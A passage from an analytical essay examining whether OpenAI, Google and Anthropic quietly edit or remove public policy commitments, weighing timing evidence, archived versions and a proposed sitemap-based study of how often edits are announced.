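Critics often point to what OpenAI was doing commercially when it made an edit. It removed the military ban while already working with DARPA, and its chief executive signed the tax return with the shorter mission 20 days after the restructuring. The closest match in timing involves OpenAI's advertising business. Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, a post on an individual's blog, notes that OpenAI updated the policy on 9 February 2026, the day it began testing ads in ChatGPT.

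An edit made within a few weeks of a business event is weak evidence that the two are connected, because OpenAI rarely goes a month without a large contract, funding round or product launch. If such events came every 30 days, every edit would fall within 15 days of one. A same-day match is much harder to put down to chance, and in the advertising case the connection is almost certainly real. But a company that starts showing ads has to describe the new uses of data, so routine legal work would produce the same timing. The match shows that business plans drive some edits, but not whether OpenAI wanted anyone to notice them.

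Readers can easily infer a motive from an edit's date or its position on the page. When OpenAI added a short list of users' legal rights to the policy, Somantix Ledger's *OpenAI Adds a Rights List, Pinned Directly to the Ad Disclosure* conceded that the change was small but focused on its placement next to the passage on ads. The list gives people useful information wherever it appears.

### Google and Anthropic

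Other AI developers have removed commitments in much the same way. In 2018 Google published AI principles with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google wrote the principles after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Defense Department contract, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

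*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the section was still there on 30 January 2025. Google updated the principles on 4 February, so the change happened within five days. The old text is well documented. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots, and GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for Weapons Development, Surveillance* cites a copy in the Wayback Machine.

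Google published a blog post the same day arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI, and a spokesperson sent it to Love and colleagues when they asked for comment. Data Center Dynamics read the post as a defence of the decision. Google gave the public a date and a political reason at once, whereas OpenAI mentioned its national security work in January 2024 only after several days and a reporter's questions. Google's timing also drew suspicion. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report carried by Fortune, pointed out that Google's chief executive had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks before.

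Anthropic's edit was closer to silent. By early March 2025 it had deleted several voluntary commitments, made with the Biden administration in 2023, from its transparency hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. These included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery stayed up. The Midas Project found the deletion, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* says Anthropic appears to have given no notice. Jack Clark, the former OpenAI communications director who co-founded Anthropic, later said the company still intended to honour its commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports. If he was right, the edit made the page a less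 accurate guide to the company's position.

A year later Anthropic made a much larger retreat openly. In February 2026 it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, that dropped its promise to pause development if its models outran its safety measures. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company now decides for itself whether to continue. The argument for the change was that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind and do little to reduce overall risk. The newsletter article *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* counters that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

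Both OpenAI and Anthropic published a new version of their main safety policy when they weakened it, but said nothing when they trimmed an ordinary web page. This fits routine editing better than concealment, because the companies gave more notice of the more damaging change. But regularly cutting public commitments from web pages without notice misleads readers whatever the motive. Three heavily watched companies are also a poor sample, and nobody has published a reliable base rate for Google or Anthropic.

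### The critics' case and the company's

The harshest reading of OpenAI's record is in "The OpenAI Files", which The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog group, released on 18 June 2025. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) announces a report based on more than 200 sources, including dozens of accounts from former employees. The report's allegations include repeated failures to keep safety commitments and attempts to silence critics with restrictive nondisclosure agreements and threats to the shares those critics had already earned.

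Those allegations are mainly about conduct and are background here. If a company has tried to stop former staff from criticising it, it deserves less benefit of the doubt when it doesn't announce an edit. But this doesn't show that the people who updated a help page had the same aim. The people who compiled the allegations were also campaigning against the restructuring, and only some of what they feared from it happened. The caps on investors' profits were removed, but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's board. The Midas Project also finds many of the edits itself, so its campaigning affects which ones are reported.

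The best evidence against concealment is that OpenAI keeps older versions of its policies online, which a company trying to hide its old promises would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, links to the previous version at the top, as do the usage policies, and several other superseded documents are still on its website. Anyone can use the older text to check a tracker's claim. For example, ConductAtlas reported in September that OpenAI had removed references to its video tool Sora, and the May version of the privacy policy did name Sora beside ChatGPT in its opening paragraph.

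This defence covers only documents whose old wording lawyers expect to need. OpenAI doesn't link to earlier versions of its help pages, careers pages or launch posts, where outsiders found many of the undated edits. It clearly knows how to preserve old pages, so it has left out these links either by choice or through neglect.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

OpenAI's internal edit histories would help most in answering this question. They should show who asked for a change, what reason they gave and whether anyone suggested telling readers. For the military ban, the drafts of the changelog entry would be the most revealing. If an early draft mentioned the military and someone cut the line, that would be concealment. If nobody had thought to list the deletion, the omission would look like carelessness.

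Courts can force a company to hand over records like these, but only if they are relevant to the dispute. The suits California and Florida have brought concern OpenAI's conduct, so its edit histories may never come up. The Intercept's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced contract documents because the government held them, but the act doesn't cover a private company's own files.

Outsiders don't need a court to find out which pages may have changed. OpenAI publishes a sitemap, a file that lists its website's pages for search engines, with the time each was last modified. The entry for its news page, for example, gives 10 June 2026 at 04:45 UTC. The file doesn't show what changed, and republishing an identical page might reset the time. But someone who saved the sitemap daily would have a list of possibly altered pages that didn't depend on a journalist's suspicions and included pages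 nobody watches.

With such a list, researchers could have two people rate each substantive edit as good or bad for the public, without knowing whether OpenAI had announced it, and then compare how often the company announced each kind. If it announced 80% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones, a standard statistical test would need about two dozen of each to detect the gap reliably. The documents that ConductAtlas follows yielded one clear example of each in about seven months. At that rate, collecting enough examples would take more than a decade, so researchers would have to cover far more of OpenAI's website, or several developers at once.
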